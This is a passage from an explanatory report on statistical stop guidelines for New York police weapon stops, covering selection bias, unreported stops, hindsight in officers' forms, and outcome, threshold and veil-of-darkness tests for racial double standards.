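These results come from a model built to find guns, so we can't use them to estimate how many guns officers would have found with the short score. The points in that score come from stops in which most of the weapons found were knives, and a suspicious object might well be a better sign of a knife than of a gun. A department that cares mainly about guns should probably fit its guideline to guns and accept that it will need to make more stops.

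### Who would no longer be stopped?

Black people made up 61% of all weapon stops, but 44% of the top tenth as ranked by the full model and 49% as ranked by the short score. So if officers had made only the top tenth of stops, the people they stopped would have been less disproportionately Black.

This accounts for less of the benefit to Black New Yorkers than it may seem. The following numbers are calculated from the full model's shares.

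| People stopped | All weapon stops | Top tenth only | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 175,800 | 12,700 | 93% |
| Everyone else | 112,400 | 16,100 | 86% |

If the department had instead cancelled nine in ten stops at random, stops of Black people would have fallen by 90%, to about 17,600. Choosing the stops with the model would have removed about 4,900 more, so about 97% of the reduction for Black people comes from making fewer stops overall.

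The choice of stops matters more for the disparity. Officers originally stopped about 1.6 Black people for every person of another race. In the top tenth of stops, that ratio was about 0.8 to one, so Black people's chance of being stopped would have halved relative to everyone else's. With the short score, it would have fallen by about two fifths.

A milder guideline would have changed the racial make-up of stops much less. Based on the shares given earlier, if the department had only dropped the stops with less than a 1% chance of success, the Black share of stops would have fallen from 61% to about 55%, and the Hispanic share would have risen from 30% to about 35%. Together, the two groups would still have made up 89% of the people stopped, down from 91%. A department therefore cannot expect to find nearly all of the same weapons and also get the large change in racial make-up that Goel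 and colleagues report for the top tenth of stops.

The racial make-up of those stopped also does not improve automatically when police make fewer stops. NYCLU's annual counts show that recorded stops of all kinds fell by 93% between 2011 and 2014, from 685,724 to 45,787. Black people made up just over half of those stopped in both years. The department had no stop guideline at the time, so these figures are not evidence against one, but they suggest that the racial make-up depends on which stops police drop.

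Even under a guideline, officers would find weapons less often when they stopped Black people than when they stopped Hispanic or white people. *WILDS* describes a similar replay with a model that did not use race, and with the threshold set to find 60% of the weapons. Among stops above the threshold, officers found a weapon in about 14% of stops of Black people, 18% of stops of Hispanic people and 36% of stops of white people. In a version without precincts, the rate was about 7.5% in the Bronx and 22% in Manhattan.

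Hit rates can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold, because the threshold sets the minimum chance of a hit for a stop, not the average. If many stops of Black people are only just above the threshold and many stops of white people are far above it, the hit rate will be lower for Black people.

Black people were the majority in the data, so a lack of examples seems unlikely to explain the model's results for them. When the *WILDS* researchers fitted the model only to stops of Black people, the hit rate for Black people did not improve. The researchers suggest that the recorded facts may be less informative for some groups and places, in which case a better model would need new kinds of information about each stop.

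### What happened when officers cut back by themselves?

In late 2013, after several court rulings against the NYPD's use of stops and the election of a mayor who opposed it, officers made far fewer stops. This allowed Goel and colleagues to compare the model's choices with the officers' own. Officers made 3,985 weapon stops in the last four months of 2013, down 88% from 33,683 in the same months of 2012. The hit rate rose from 3% to 11%.

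Officers could tell fairly well which stops were worth making. But if they had made the 3,985 stops that the model ranked highest, Goel and colleagues would have expected a hit rate of 17%, or roughly 680 weapons instead of 440 from the same number of stops.

By this comparison, officers achieved more than half of the possible improvement without a formula. A department that wants fewer fruitless stops could therefore achieve much of this improvement by telling officers to make fewer stops. A guideline should be judged by what it adds to that, which here is still a substantial six percentage points.

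However, the comparison is rough because the 11% is what officers recorded in 2013, while the 17% is a prediction of the rate if officers had followed the guideline. Fewer people may have carried weapons in late 2013, or they may have hidden them better. Officers may also have become less likely to fill in a form when they found nothing, which would exaggerate the rise to 11%.

### What the replay leaves out

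The replay covers only people whom officers stopped, so "half of the weapons" means half of the weapons officers found in these stops, not half of all the weapons people were carrying in New York.

Officers also did not look for a weapon in every stop. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, which used a narrower definition of a weapon stop, counted 376,488 of them from 2008 to 2012, and officers frisked or searched the person in 325,800. In the other 13%, an officer could have let an armed person go without knowing it, and the form would show no weapon. If officers were less likely to frisk some kinds of people, the model would underestimate those people's chance of having a weapon.

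Some stops are missing from the data because the officer never filled in a form. The NYPD Monitor checked body-camera videos from 2025 and found no report for 26% of the stops in the audit sample. That figure applies only to the sample, and nobody knows how many stops went unreported in 2011 and 2012. If officers mostly failed to report stops that found nothing, the true hit rate was below 3%, and a guideline could have prevented more fruitless stops than the replay suggests.

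The replay also assumes that officers would have followed the rule perfectly and filled in their forms as before. But an officer who knows that a "suspicious object" is worth three points might start to see more of them. People who carry weapons could also learn what officers look for and hide their weapons better.

Some evidence suggests that the most useful signs do not change quickly. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* also analysed stops from 2014, when officers were making far fewer of them. The best short rule for that year predicted a weapon if the stop was on public transit, or if the reason was a suspicious bulge or object. Both reasons also add points to the score that Goel and colleagues fitted to stops from 2009 and 2010. But officers in 2014 were not using a stop score, so they had no reason to change what they wrote on the form to reach a threshold.

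## Can a sound rule be built on records that officers write themselves?

The forms used to build a stop guideline have three faults. They cover only the people officers decided to stop, officers do not fill one in for every stop, and the reasons officers tick may be mistaken or chosen afterward to make a stop look justified.

### The people officers did not stop

Police records cover only the people whom officers chose to stop, and the error this causes is called selection bias. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) worked out how it distorts comparisons between racial groups. They studied the use of force, but the problem can affect comparisons of anything that happens after a stop begins.

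Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians in similar circumstances. In each group, 100 people do something so alarming that officers would stop anyone for it, and officers use force on 30 of them. Another 100 in each group make a "furtive movement". Officers stop only the Black pedestrians who do this, and use force on 10 of those 100.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People officers saw | 1,000 | 1,000 |
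| People they stopped | 200 | 100 |
| People they used force on | 40 | 30 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 30% |
| Force per person seen | 4% | 3% |

A researcher who has only the stop forms can't calculate the last row. Ten Black people faced force that they would not have faced had they been white, yet in the row above, officers seem to treat white people more harshly. Adding more facts about each stop would not reveal these cases, because the forms include no white people who made the same movement.

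Knox and colleagues derive a correction. In its simplest form, which ignores differences in circumstances, it is:

corrected difference = recorded difference + ρ × rate of force in stops of white people

Here ρ is the share of stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. In the example ρ is 100 out of 200, or 0.5, so the corrected difference is −10 + 0.5 × 30 = +5 percentage points. Five percent of 200 stops gives the ten people.

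ρ is hard to estimate because police records alone contain almost no information about it. Knox and colleagues took a value of 32% for Black people from earlier work by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, who compared stops with previous arrests. They also calculated a minimum of 34% from the hit rates in *Precinct or Prejudice*, using a kind of test for double standards explained in the next section. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two methods are quite different, though both start from police records.

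They then applied the correction to a study by the economist Roland Fryer, which used about five million New York stops from 2003 to 2013. Officers used force on Black and Hispanic people nearly 780,000 times, mostly by laying hands on them. The uncorrected method implied that 10% of these uses of force would not have happened to a white person. With the correction, the figure was 39%.

*Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports a coding error. One set of estimates about Black people used ρ = 0.35 instead of 0.32. Fixing this changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

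The assumptions matter more than the coding error. One is that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person go. This could be wrong if, for example, officers assume that a white man in a mostly Black neighbourhood has come to buy drugs, although leaving out drug stops gave similar results. Another is that the facts on the form are enough to make encounters with different groups comparable. The 39% is therefore much less certain than a count of recorded stops, but the uncorrected 10% also depends on the assumption that officers never discriminate in choosing whom to stop.

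*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020), a reply to Knox and colleagues, accepts that the records hide discrimination. But it objects that even a correct estimate for the people stopped does not measure discrimination among everyone officers encounter. The reply uses Bayes' formula to avoid estimating how likely each encounter was to end in a stop. This requires the racial make-up of the people on whom officers used force and of all the people they encountered. In the example, officers encounter 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians and use force on 40 and 30 of them respectively, so a Black pedestrian's risk of force is a third higher than a white pedestrian's.

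Police do not record all their encounters, so researchers must estimate the racial make-up of those encounters from other data. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) uses mobility data, which show where people spend time, and tests how much its New York results depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Gonçalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, instead use the fact that some officers make arrests much more readily than others. If officers who arrest few people arrest mostly Black people, while colleagues who arrest many people in similar circumstances arrest a more mixed group, the comparison gives some evidence of whom the first officers let go. In Chicago and Seattle, Black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of those whom officers could have arrested. Correcting for this difference doubled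 the estimated racial disparity in the use of force.

The method depends on comparing officers who meet similar people, and it has not resolved any questions about New York stops. Using it there would require anonymous officer codes, which some researchers have had but which are not in the public data.

### What this does to a guideline

Goel and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. Their guideline only filters stops that officers were about to make, so it doesn't depend on how many other pedestrians are armed. The correction for force could not provide that number anyway, because we know that officers used no force on people they never stopped, but we don't know whether those people were armed.

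The reply does not fully solve the problem, because officers who discriminate in choosing whom to stop may tick the same box on weaker evidence for one group than for another. Suppose officers stop Black men for slight bulges under their jackets and white men only for obvious ones, and tick "suspicious bulge" each time. They find five weapons in 100 stops of Black men and four in 20 stops of white men, which makes nine in 120 stops overall, or 7.5%. A guideline with a 6% threshold that ignores race would allow all these stops, even though the chance of finding a weapon on the Black men was only 5%.

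A model that includes race can correct for this, and the full New York model's estimates matched the actual hit rates within each racial group. But the short score leaves race out. Its separate thresholds for each area would remove some of the error if officers in different precincts had different habits, but not if the same officers treated the two groups differently on the same block.

Filtering also can't make officers stop the white people they previously ignored, so it can only reduce the resulting disparity by dropping stops of other people. In the first example, a guideline that dropped all stops for furtive movements would remove the extra 100 stops of Black people. Furtive movements add no points to the New York score, but those stops could still go ahead in areas with low thresholds.

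### Fair on the forms, unfair in the city

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows why a rule adjusted to make the same proportion of mistakes for each group can still be unfair when the records come from biased choices. The adjustment makes the rule equally accurate for each group among the people in the records, who may differ from the people to whom police will apply it.

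A hypothetical city has 1,000 unarmed Black residents and 1,000 unarmed white residents. In each group, the model rates 20 people as very suspicious, 80 as somewhat suspicious, and 900 as ordinary. Officers have stopped all 100 of the suspicious people in each group, plus 400 of the Black residents rated ordinary. The records therefore include 500 unarmed Black people and 100 unarmed white people.

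A designer now sets a threshold for each group so that the rule wrongly targets 20% of the unarmed people in the records. Among white people, the rule targets the 20 who look very suspicious. Among Black people, it has to target 100, so it also includes those who look somewhat suspicious. If police apply this rule to the whole city, they will target 10% of unarmed Black residents and 2% of unarmed white residents. The earlier stops of ordinary-looking Black people made the rule seem more lenient towards Black people than it was.

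Kallus and Zhou call what remains after such an adjustment "residual unfairness". They prove that, under certain conditions, it harms the same group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged. To test this on New York's weapon stops, they fitted a logistic regression and chose thresholds that wrongly targeted 11% of unarmed people in every group. They then estimated what would happen if police applied the rule to the city's population.

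| Group | Wrongly targeted, recorded stops | Wrongly targeted, whole city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A stricter adjustment also made the share of armed people whom the rule missed equal across groups. The gaps became smaller, but the rule still wrongly targeted 22% of unarmed white Hispanic people, compared with 15% of unarmed white people.

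The figures for the whole city are unreliable. Kallus and Zhou calculated them by weighting the stops so that the mix of races and precincts matched the city's population. This assumes that, within each race and precinct, residents otherwise resemble the people officers stopped, even in the reasons for suspicion. But most residents don't have a suspicious bulge or act as a lookout. The general argument is sound without these figures, but they are poor predictions of how many New Yorkers a real rule would target.

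Kallus and Zhou also acknowledge that they tested a different use of the model. Goel and colleagues proposed a filter on officers' choices, while Kallus and Zhou examined a rule that chooses whom to target. Their case study is therefore not a valid criticism of the New York guideline itself, but it is a strong reason not to turn the guideline into a targeting tool later, as a department that already has the software might be tempted to do.

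A weaker version of the problem does apply to a filter. Suppose officers would stop 10% of unarmed Black residents and 2% of unarmed white residents, and a guideline allows 20% of those stops in each group. The filter makes the same proportion of mistakes for both groups, and the share of unarmed residents stopped falls to 2% for Black residents and 0.4% for white residents. A department could honestly say that its filter treats stops of unarmed people equally, even though unarmed Black residents are still five times as likely to be stopped as unarmed white residents.

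### Stops that nobody wrote down

The best recent evidence on unrecorded stops comes from body-worn cameras. *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk* (Denerstein, 2025), which was sent to the federal court, contains a study by Kathleen Doherty and Annie Chen of the City University of New York. It covers encounters with pedestrians from 16 March to 15 May 2022. Twelve retired New York judges watched the videos and read any police reports. At least two judges reviewed each encounter, and a third joined if they disagreed. A finding required two judges to agree.

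The researchers drew three random samples of encounters. The largest had 1,453 in which an officer had filed a stop report or labelled the video as a stop. The second had 622 that officers had treated as low-level, meaning the person was free to leave. The third had 58 that officers had labelled as arrests or summonses without reporting a stop.

In the largest sample, officers stopped 1,569 people and filed no report for 365 of them, or 23%. In three quarters of these unreported stops, at least one officer labelled the video as a stop, but nobody filled in the form for anyone involved. This looks more like neglect than concealment, since an officer trying to hide a stop would presumably not label it as one. The judges also found the reported and unreported stops lawful at almost the same rate, 72% and 71%.

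The low-level sample suggests a larger undercount. Only 3% of those encounters included an unreported stop, but officers recorded about 200,000 low-level encounters in the two months. If the 3% held for all of them, about 6,000 would include an unreported stop, compared with about 3,400 encounters that officers had reported or labelled as stops. The researchers warn that the data do not allow a precise projection. They also could not see stops for which officers did not turn on a camera or file a report.

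The effect of missing records on a guideline depends on which stops are missing as well as how many. Suppose officers make 1,000 stops of some kind and find weapons in 50 of them, a hit rate of 5%. If they report all 50 hits but only 700 of the 950 stops that found nothing, the recorded hit rate is 6.7%, and a guideline with a 6% threshold will wrongly allow such stops. If they report all the stops that found nothing but only 30 of the hits, the recorded rate is 3.1%, and a guideline with a 4% threshold will wrongly rule them out.

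In the largest sample, unreported stops were more likely than reported ones to end in an arrest (47% compared with about a third). An officer who is already writing an arrest report may not bother with a second form. But in the low-level sample, the unreported stops mostly turned up little. Officers searched only three of the 20 people, and suspected weapon possession is not among the listed reasons for stopping them. Omitting these stops seriously distorts the number of stops in the city but probably has less effect on estimates for weapon stops.

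All this concerns 2022, but the stops behind the New York guideline took place more than a decade earlier, before the department's officers wore cameras, and reporting habits may have been different then.

Defenders of a guideline can point out that it is harder for officers to hide or invent a weapon find than a reason for a stop, because a find usually leaves other evidence, such as an arrest report and the weapon itself. Researchers could check arrest reports for successful stops missing from the forms. But a stop where officers find nothing may leave no other record, and adding only the successful ones would make the hit rate too high.

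Officers sometimes leave part of a form blank. Kher, Lee and Hardin (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data*, examined what happens when officers omit the driver's race. In Belmont County, Ohio, officers found contraband on 21% of the Black drivers they searched and 14% of the white drivers. But they also searched 647 drivers whose race they didn't record, and found contraband on only four of them. If all 647 were Black, the rate for Black drivers would drop to about 6%, well below the rate for white drivers.

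The unknown drivers were surely not all Black, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on their race. Kher and colleagues found that in 71 of 87 Ohio counties with missing data, the missing entries could change which group had the higher hit rate. Ohio was unusual, however. The same was true of only two of 60 police departments or counties in Maryland and two of 32 in Colorado. Missing race entries would not affect the points in the New York score, which ignores race, but they could badly mislead anyone checking whether a guideline was fair.

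### Reasons that fit the stop

Even when officers fill in the whole form, they know by then how the stop turned out and that they may have to defend it. If a case goes to court, a defence lawyer can compare the form with the officer's testimony. This gives officers a reason to tick whatever would justify the stop, whether or not they had it in mind at the time.

Fagan and Geller, in *Following the Script*, analysed the reasons officers gave, in ticked boxes and written descriptions, for 4.4 million New York stops. They found that officers had come to share standard accounts of suspicion, or "scripts", which varied with the suspect's race and the neighbourhood. Officers can follow a script without lying, since those who train and patrol together may learn to notice the same things and describe them in the same words. But if a form mainly records the usual account for that sort of person and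 place, it contains little information about the person the officer stopped.

"High crime area" is easier to check than most reasons officers give for a stop, because it can be compared with crime statistics. In *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (2019), Grunwald and Fagan made this comparison for more than two million New York stops from 2007 to 2012. Officers ticked the "high crime area" box in 57% of stops. In 98% of the city's census areas, which average about a twentieth of a square mile, they ticked it in at least 30% of stops. Crime rates explained only about 1% of the variation in whether they ticked it.

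Which officer made the stop mattered more. After taking location into account, about a quarter of officers ticked the "high crime" box in about 25% of their stops, while another 40% ticked it in more than 75% of theirs. The same officer in the same area was also more likely to tick it when stopping a young Black man. Going from an area with almost no Black residents to an entirely Black one raised the chance of a tick more than going from the safest area in the city to the most dangerous.

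Grunwald and Fagan found that when officers ticked "high crime area" as a reason for a stop, they were less likely to find a weapon or make an arrest, after accounting for the other reasons on the form. One explanation is that officers tick this box to strengthen their weakest cases.

Goel and colleagues fitted their guideline to whether officers found a weapon. It would have been a mistake to base it on the reasons officers say they rely on or the boxes they tick most often. A reason that officers tick almost everywhere has little power to predict weapons, so the method tends to discard it. "High crime area" and "furtive movements" both received no points. The score's area thresholds also use the precinct where the stop took place, not the officer's opinion of the neighbourhood.

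The body-camera study gives another reason to distrust the forms. The judges found that 36% of weapon stops were unlawful in some respect (the stop itself or a later frisk or search), compared with 9% of stops for other suspected crimes. Among stops that officers began on their own initiative, 46% were unlawful. As in Denerstein's later audits, supervisors missed nearly all of the problems, catching only two of the 117 reported stops that the judges found lacked adequate grounds. Some supervisors may be lenient, but a form can evidently look adequate to a supervisor even when a judge who has seen the video would find the stop unjustified.

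A guideline can still predict well when its data include unlawful stops. If officers stop people on flimsy evidence and find nothing, the records help identify which kinds of stops to drop. But an unlawful search that finds a knife also counts as a success, so the model may give points to the reason the officer recorded for it. The judges' findings are therefore a reason not to treat a high score as proof that a stop was justified.

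### Can one trust a "suspicious object"?

The item worth the most points in the New York score, a suspicious object, is also unusually vulnerable to hindsight. An officer who stops a man on a hunch and finds a knife in his pocket may sincerely come to believe that he noticed something there before the stop, and tick the box.

Suppose that in 1,000 weapon stops, officers actually notice a suspicious object 100 times and find ten weapons in those stops. In the other 900 they find 20 weapons, and afterward they tick "suspicious object" on the forms for 10 of those 20. The forms show 110 stops for a suspicious object, with weapons found in 20 of them, or 18%. But an officer following the guideline would have to decide before searching anyone, and would find a weapon in only 10% of such stops.

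Goel and colleagues can reply that their model, which used the forms, predicted weapons when they tested it on later years. This is good evidence that the ticks aren't random, but it does little to rule out hindsight, because officers in 2011 and 2012 also filled in the form after the stop. If they kept choosing reasons to match what they found, the model would still predict weapons in those years.

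The knife in the example was real, but the error is in the link between the knife and the reason for the stop. Recording the knife accurately does not correct that error, so it doesn't help much here that a weapon is harder to invent than a reason.

Hindsight is unlikely to explain all of the model's success. The chance of finding a weapon differed greatly between places, and officers cannot choose the precinct afterward to fit what they found. Their hit rate also rose when they cut back their stops in late 2013, which suggests that they could often recognise a promising stop in advance. We can't tell from this whether they did so by noticing suspicious objects.

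Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by refitting the model without the reasons that officers tick, using only facts such as place, time and whether a radio call prompted the stop. The loss of accuracy would give a rough upper limit on how much hindsight adds to the original model's accuracy. For a more direct test, someone who doesn't know the outcome could watch body-camera video of each stop up to the moment before the frisk and tick the boxes independently. If "suspicious object" predicted weapons much less well on those forms than on the officers' own, three points would be too many for it.

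## How can one tell whether police held groups to different standards?

The main fairness argument for a stop guideline is that it would replace a double standard with a common one. This argument requires evidence that a double standard existed. If officers already applied the same threshold to everyone, a guideline could still spare people fruitless stops, but this fairness argument would not apply.

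A disparity in stops does not by itself show that police held groups to different standards, since it can have other causes. In a benchmark test, researchers compare each group's stops with its share of the population. They can adjust the comparison for differences such as age, but not for everything an officer sees on the street.

### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how decisions turn out, a method called the outcome test. If officers demand equally strong evidence before searching people from two groups, they should find weapons equally often in both. If searches of one group succeed less often, officers are probably searching its members on weaker evidence. A researcher using the test needs to know only whom the officers searched and what they found, not what they saw before the search.

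This test gives strong evidence of a double standard in New York, where the hit rate for weapon stops in 2011 and 2012 was 2.5% for Black people and 11% for white people.

But the outcome test can be wrong, as an example in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows. Suppose some members of group A have a 1% chance of carrying a weapon and the others have a 75% chance. In group B, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers can easily tell the low-chance people from the high-chance people, and they search everyone whose chance is above 10%. If they search 20 people in each group, they find 15 weapons in group A and 10 in group B. Group B's hit rate is 50%, compared with 75% for group A, so the outcome test suggests a double standard against group B, although officers applied the same 10% threshold to everyone.

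This problem is called inframarginality, because the hit rate includes people far above the margin at which officers only just decide to search.

The test can also miss a real double standard. Suppose officers search 20 members of group C who each have a 50% chance of carrying a weapon, and ignore those with a 5% chance. In group D, they search 20 people who each have a 75% chance and ten who each have a 5% chance. They find a weapon on about half the people they search in each group, but they search members of group D on evidence they ignore in group C.

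### How much of the New York gap is location?

Officers mostly stopped Black and white people in different places, so the gap between 2.5% and 11% could partly reflect location. They made most of their weapon stops in the areas with the most murders, where most residents were Black or Hispanic, and there they seemed to stop people of every race on less evidence. Goel and colleagues therefore compared hit rates within each precinct, separately for public housing, public transit and everywhere else. Within these smaller areas, the hit rate for white people was on average 2.0 times the rate for Black people, compared with 4.5 times citywide.

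Other circumstances, such as age and time of day, might explain some of the remaining gap. To adjust for them, Goel and colleagues used their full model on 178,742 stops of Black people to estimate the chance of finding a weapon if each person had been white and everything else on the form had stayed the same. The average estimate was 3.8%, but officers actually found weapons in 2.5% of these stops.

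About 7.2 percentage points of the original 8.5-point gap are associated with the recorded circumstances of the stops, especially location. The remaining 1.3 points are still a large proportional difference, since white people stopped in the same recorded circumstances were about 50% more likely to have a weapon.

Stops in public housing show how much location matters. Officers stopped 42,941 Black people there in the two years, with a hit rate of 1%. The model predicts that the rate would have been 1.3% if those people had been white, but 2% if they had been stopped on the street in the same precinct.

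The 3.8% also explains the finding by Knox and colleagues, described in the previous section, that at least 34% of stops of Black people would not have happened if the person had been white. If officers had stopped Black people only on grounds they accepted for white people, the hit rate should have been about 3.8%. Extra stops must have lowered it to 2.5%. Even if none of the extra stops found a weapon, they would have to make up 1 − 2.5/3.8, or 34%, of the total.

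Both calculations still compare averages, so inframarginality could affect them, though less so because the people compared are in such similar situations. They also assume that a box on the form means the same thing whoever is stopped. Goel and colleagues suggest that officers may find an object suspicious when a Black person carries it but not when a white person does. They cannot tell whether officers misjudged the chances or knowingly accepted weaker evidence.

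### Why did another study find no bias?

In *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program*, Coviello and Persico (2013) also ran an outcome test and concluded that officers were not biased against Black people. They studied 2.6 million stops of Black and white people from 2003 to 2011, for all suspected crimes, and counted a stop as a success if it ended in an arrest.

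Citywide, officers arrested about 6.1% of the white people they stopped and 5.7% of the Black people. When Coviello and Persico compared people stopped within the same precinct, Black people were instead about 0.4 percentage points more likely to be arrested. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level after allowing for variation between precincts.

They explain the reversal with an example. Suppose officers arrest 3% of the people they stop in the Bronx and 6% of those they stop in the Financial District, whatever their race. If most of the Black people they stop are in the Bronx, the citywide arrest rate will be lower for Black people even though no officer treats the races differently. Goel and colleagues make the same point about location, but the two studies disagree about what disparity remains after accounting for it.

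Comparing arrest rates may fail to reveal different standards. Suppose officers stop 1,000 white people and discover 70 offences, but let ten people off with a warning. They stop 1,000 Black people on weaker evidence, discover 60 offences, and arrest everyone they catch offending. The arrest rate is 6% in both groups because the bias in stops and the bias in arrests cancel out.

Coviello and Persico tried to rule this out by checking whether officers were more likely to arrest Black people for the same type of crime, and found no clear difference. But the form records the crime the officer suspected, which may not be what the officer found. The check still compares arrest rates in the same way, so two opposite biases could cancel out there too.

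Coviello and Persico's results for summonses, by contrast, suggest bias against Black people under the outcome test. Within precincts, stops of Black people were about 1.8 percentage points less likely to lead to a summons than stops of white people, when the average rate was only 6.3%. Coviello and Persico calculated that the arrest and summons results balance if an officer values one arrest as much as four or five summonses. They think officers plausibly value arrests at least that highly, in which case the test finds no bias against Black people. But if few stops led to both an arrest and a summons, adding the two results together shows that stops of Black people were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to lead to either one.

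The choice of outcome probably isn't the whole explanation, since Goel and colleagues report similar results when they use arrests. The two studies also cover different stops. Only about a quarter of the stops that Coviello and Persico examined were weapon stops, and they estimate a single racial difference for all types of crime. Averaging weapon stops with robbery and burglary stops could hide a double standard in the weapon stops. The evidence from Goel and colleagues is more relevant to a guideline about weapon stops.

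Another analysis, by Greg Ridgeway, also found little bias. Of about 3,000 New York officers, it identified only 15 who stopped an unusually high number of Black and Hispanic people. Comparing officers with their colleagues can identify those who differ, but it would not reveal a double standard that most officers shared.

None of these studies shows whether commanders were biased when they decided where to send officers. Coviello and Persico found more stops per resident in precincts with a larger share of Black residents. They argue that it is unclear whether extra policing favours a neighbourhood, by reducing crime, or burdens it with stops. To judge whether commanders were only trying to minimise crime, researchers would need to know how much crime an extra officer prevents in each precinct.

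### Estimating the thresholds themselves

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Goel introduced the threshold test in 2017 to avoid inframarginality by estimating each group's threshold directly. Pierson and colleagues then cut the time it takes to run on millions of stops from hours to minutes.

The test assumes that an officer judges each person's chance, *P*, of carrying a weapon, and searches everyone whose chance is above a threshold, *t*. Then:

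search rate = share of people with P > t

hit rate = average P among people with P > t

Police records contain each group's search rate and hit rate. A computer then estimates the thresholds for searching, and the spread of risk within each group, that would best explain both rates.

Pierson and colleagues describe the spread of risk with two numbers. The share of the group who have a weapon is φ, and δ measures how different armed people look from unarmed people. Officers see a signal, *x*, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 for unarmed people and on δ for armed people. A given signal implies this chance of a weapon:

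P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ) / φ) × e^(−δx + δ²/2))

If officers search everyone whose signal is above *x*, then:

search rate = (1 − φ)(1 − Φ(x)) + φ(1 − Φ(x − δ))

hit rate = φ(1 − Φ(x − δ)) / search rate

As before, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a weapon, so φ is 5%, and suppose δ is 2. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

| Signal needed for a search | Threshold | People searched | Weapons found | Hit rate |
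|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| 2 | 28% | 47 | 25 | 54% |

The hit rate is well above the threshold in both rows, so one cannot read a threshold directly from a hit rate. A low hit rate could mean that officers use a low threshold or that few people in the group are armed. The search rate helps to distinguish these explanations, because a low threshold leads to more searches, while having fewer armed people leads to fewer.

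The data alone still cannot settle the answer, because there are more unknowns than observed rates. Three racial groups in 77 precincts give 462 search and hit rates, but there are 693 unknowns if each group in each precinct has its own threshold, φ and δ. The test therefore builds φ and δ from a race effect and a precinct effect, which reduces the unknowns to about 390. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, point out that the results depend partly on such assumptions.

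Pierson and colleagues applied the test to frisks in 2.7 million New York stops from 2008 to 2012. Within precincts, they found consistently lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic people than for white people. The gap remained when they analysed the data separately by year, time of day, age and sex, and in simulations where officers' thresholds varied a good deal from stop to stop. As a check, they replaced race with the day of the week, and the test found similar thresholds for every day, as expected.

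The decision to stop someone is harder to test because the records omit people whom officers didn't stop. Pierson and colleagues assumed that officers were equally likely to encounter any resident of a precinct. Each group's share of stops should then be proportional to its share of residents multiplied by its members' chance of being stopped. From about 723,000 weapon stops, they estimated thresholds of around 6% for white people, 2% for Hispanic people and 1% for Black people.

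The people officers encounter on the street may differ from the residents, especially in business districts. Pierson and colleagues therefore varied the assumed white share of those people from half to double the census figure. The thresholds changed little, staying between 5.7% and 6.1% for white people and between 0.8% and 1.2% for Black people. This makes the finding that the threshold was lower for Black people more convincing than the exact thresholds, which still depend on the assumed spread of risk.

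Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, found a similar pattern for drivers in records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. Officers searched 2.0% of the white drivers they stopped, 3.5% of the Black drivers and 3.8% of the Hispanic drivers. The researchers analyzed search rates and hit rates together and found evidence that officers used a lower threshold for searching Black and Hispanic drivers. This suggests that the problem is not limited to New York, although searching a car after a traffic stop is a different decision from stopping a pedestrian.

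### Daylight and darkness

Another approach, the veil-of-darkness test, relies on officers finding it harder to see a person's race after dark. At 6.30 in the evening it is dark in December and light in June, so researchers can compare stops at the same time of day in different light. If Black people make up a larger share of stops in daylight than after dark, officers may be using race to decide whom to stop. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway used the test in Oakland, California, in 2006. They found that the racial make-up of stopped drivers was about the same in daylight and darkness, and concluded that there was little bias in the decision to stop.

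Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, combine this idea with the threshold test. When they ran the ordinary threshold test separately on New York stops in daylight and in darkness, it gave very different spreads of risk for the same racial groups. This is implausible if much the same people are out at that time of day. Their version requires each group in each precinct to have the same spread of risk in both conditions. It also requires the threshold in darkness to be no higher than in daylight:

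threshold in darkness = threshold in daylight − d, where d is at least 0

They kept 146,491 of the weapon stops that Pierson and colleagues had used, all made at times of day that are light in one part of the year and dark in another. Their test led to the same overall conclusion, that officers used lower thresholds for minorities. In simulations of 50 precincts, it found more of the precincts with a built-in bias than the ordinary test did, but its estimates of the thresholds were less accurate. The simulations followed the test's own assumptions, which gave it an advantage.

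The rule about thresholds in darkness is hard to justify. Suppose that in daylight officers stop Black people at a 1% chance and white people at 6%. If they cannot see race at night, they must use one threshold for everyone, perhaps 3%. The threshold for Black people then rises from 1% to 3%, which the rule does not allow.

Thresholds can be lower in darkness without being closer together, so Yuan and Ye's proof that they must be closer fails. For example, if one group's threshold falls from 50% to 45% and another's from 40% to 4%, the gap grows from 10 points to 41. Yuan and Ye's New York result therefore adds little to the evidence from the original threshold test.

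Yuan and Ye also found that the estimated bias fell substantially at night in some brightly lit precincts, where officers could presumably still see people's race, but hardly changed in some dark precincts. They think changes in policing practices may explain this pattern. It could also mean that the test does not isolate the effect of darkness.

### Comparing people who pose the same risk

Jung and colleagues use a different method, which they call risk-adjusted regression. They estimate each person's chance of having a weapon, then test whether officers frisk people of different races equally often when that chance is the same.

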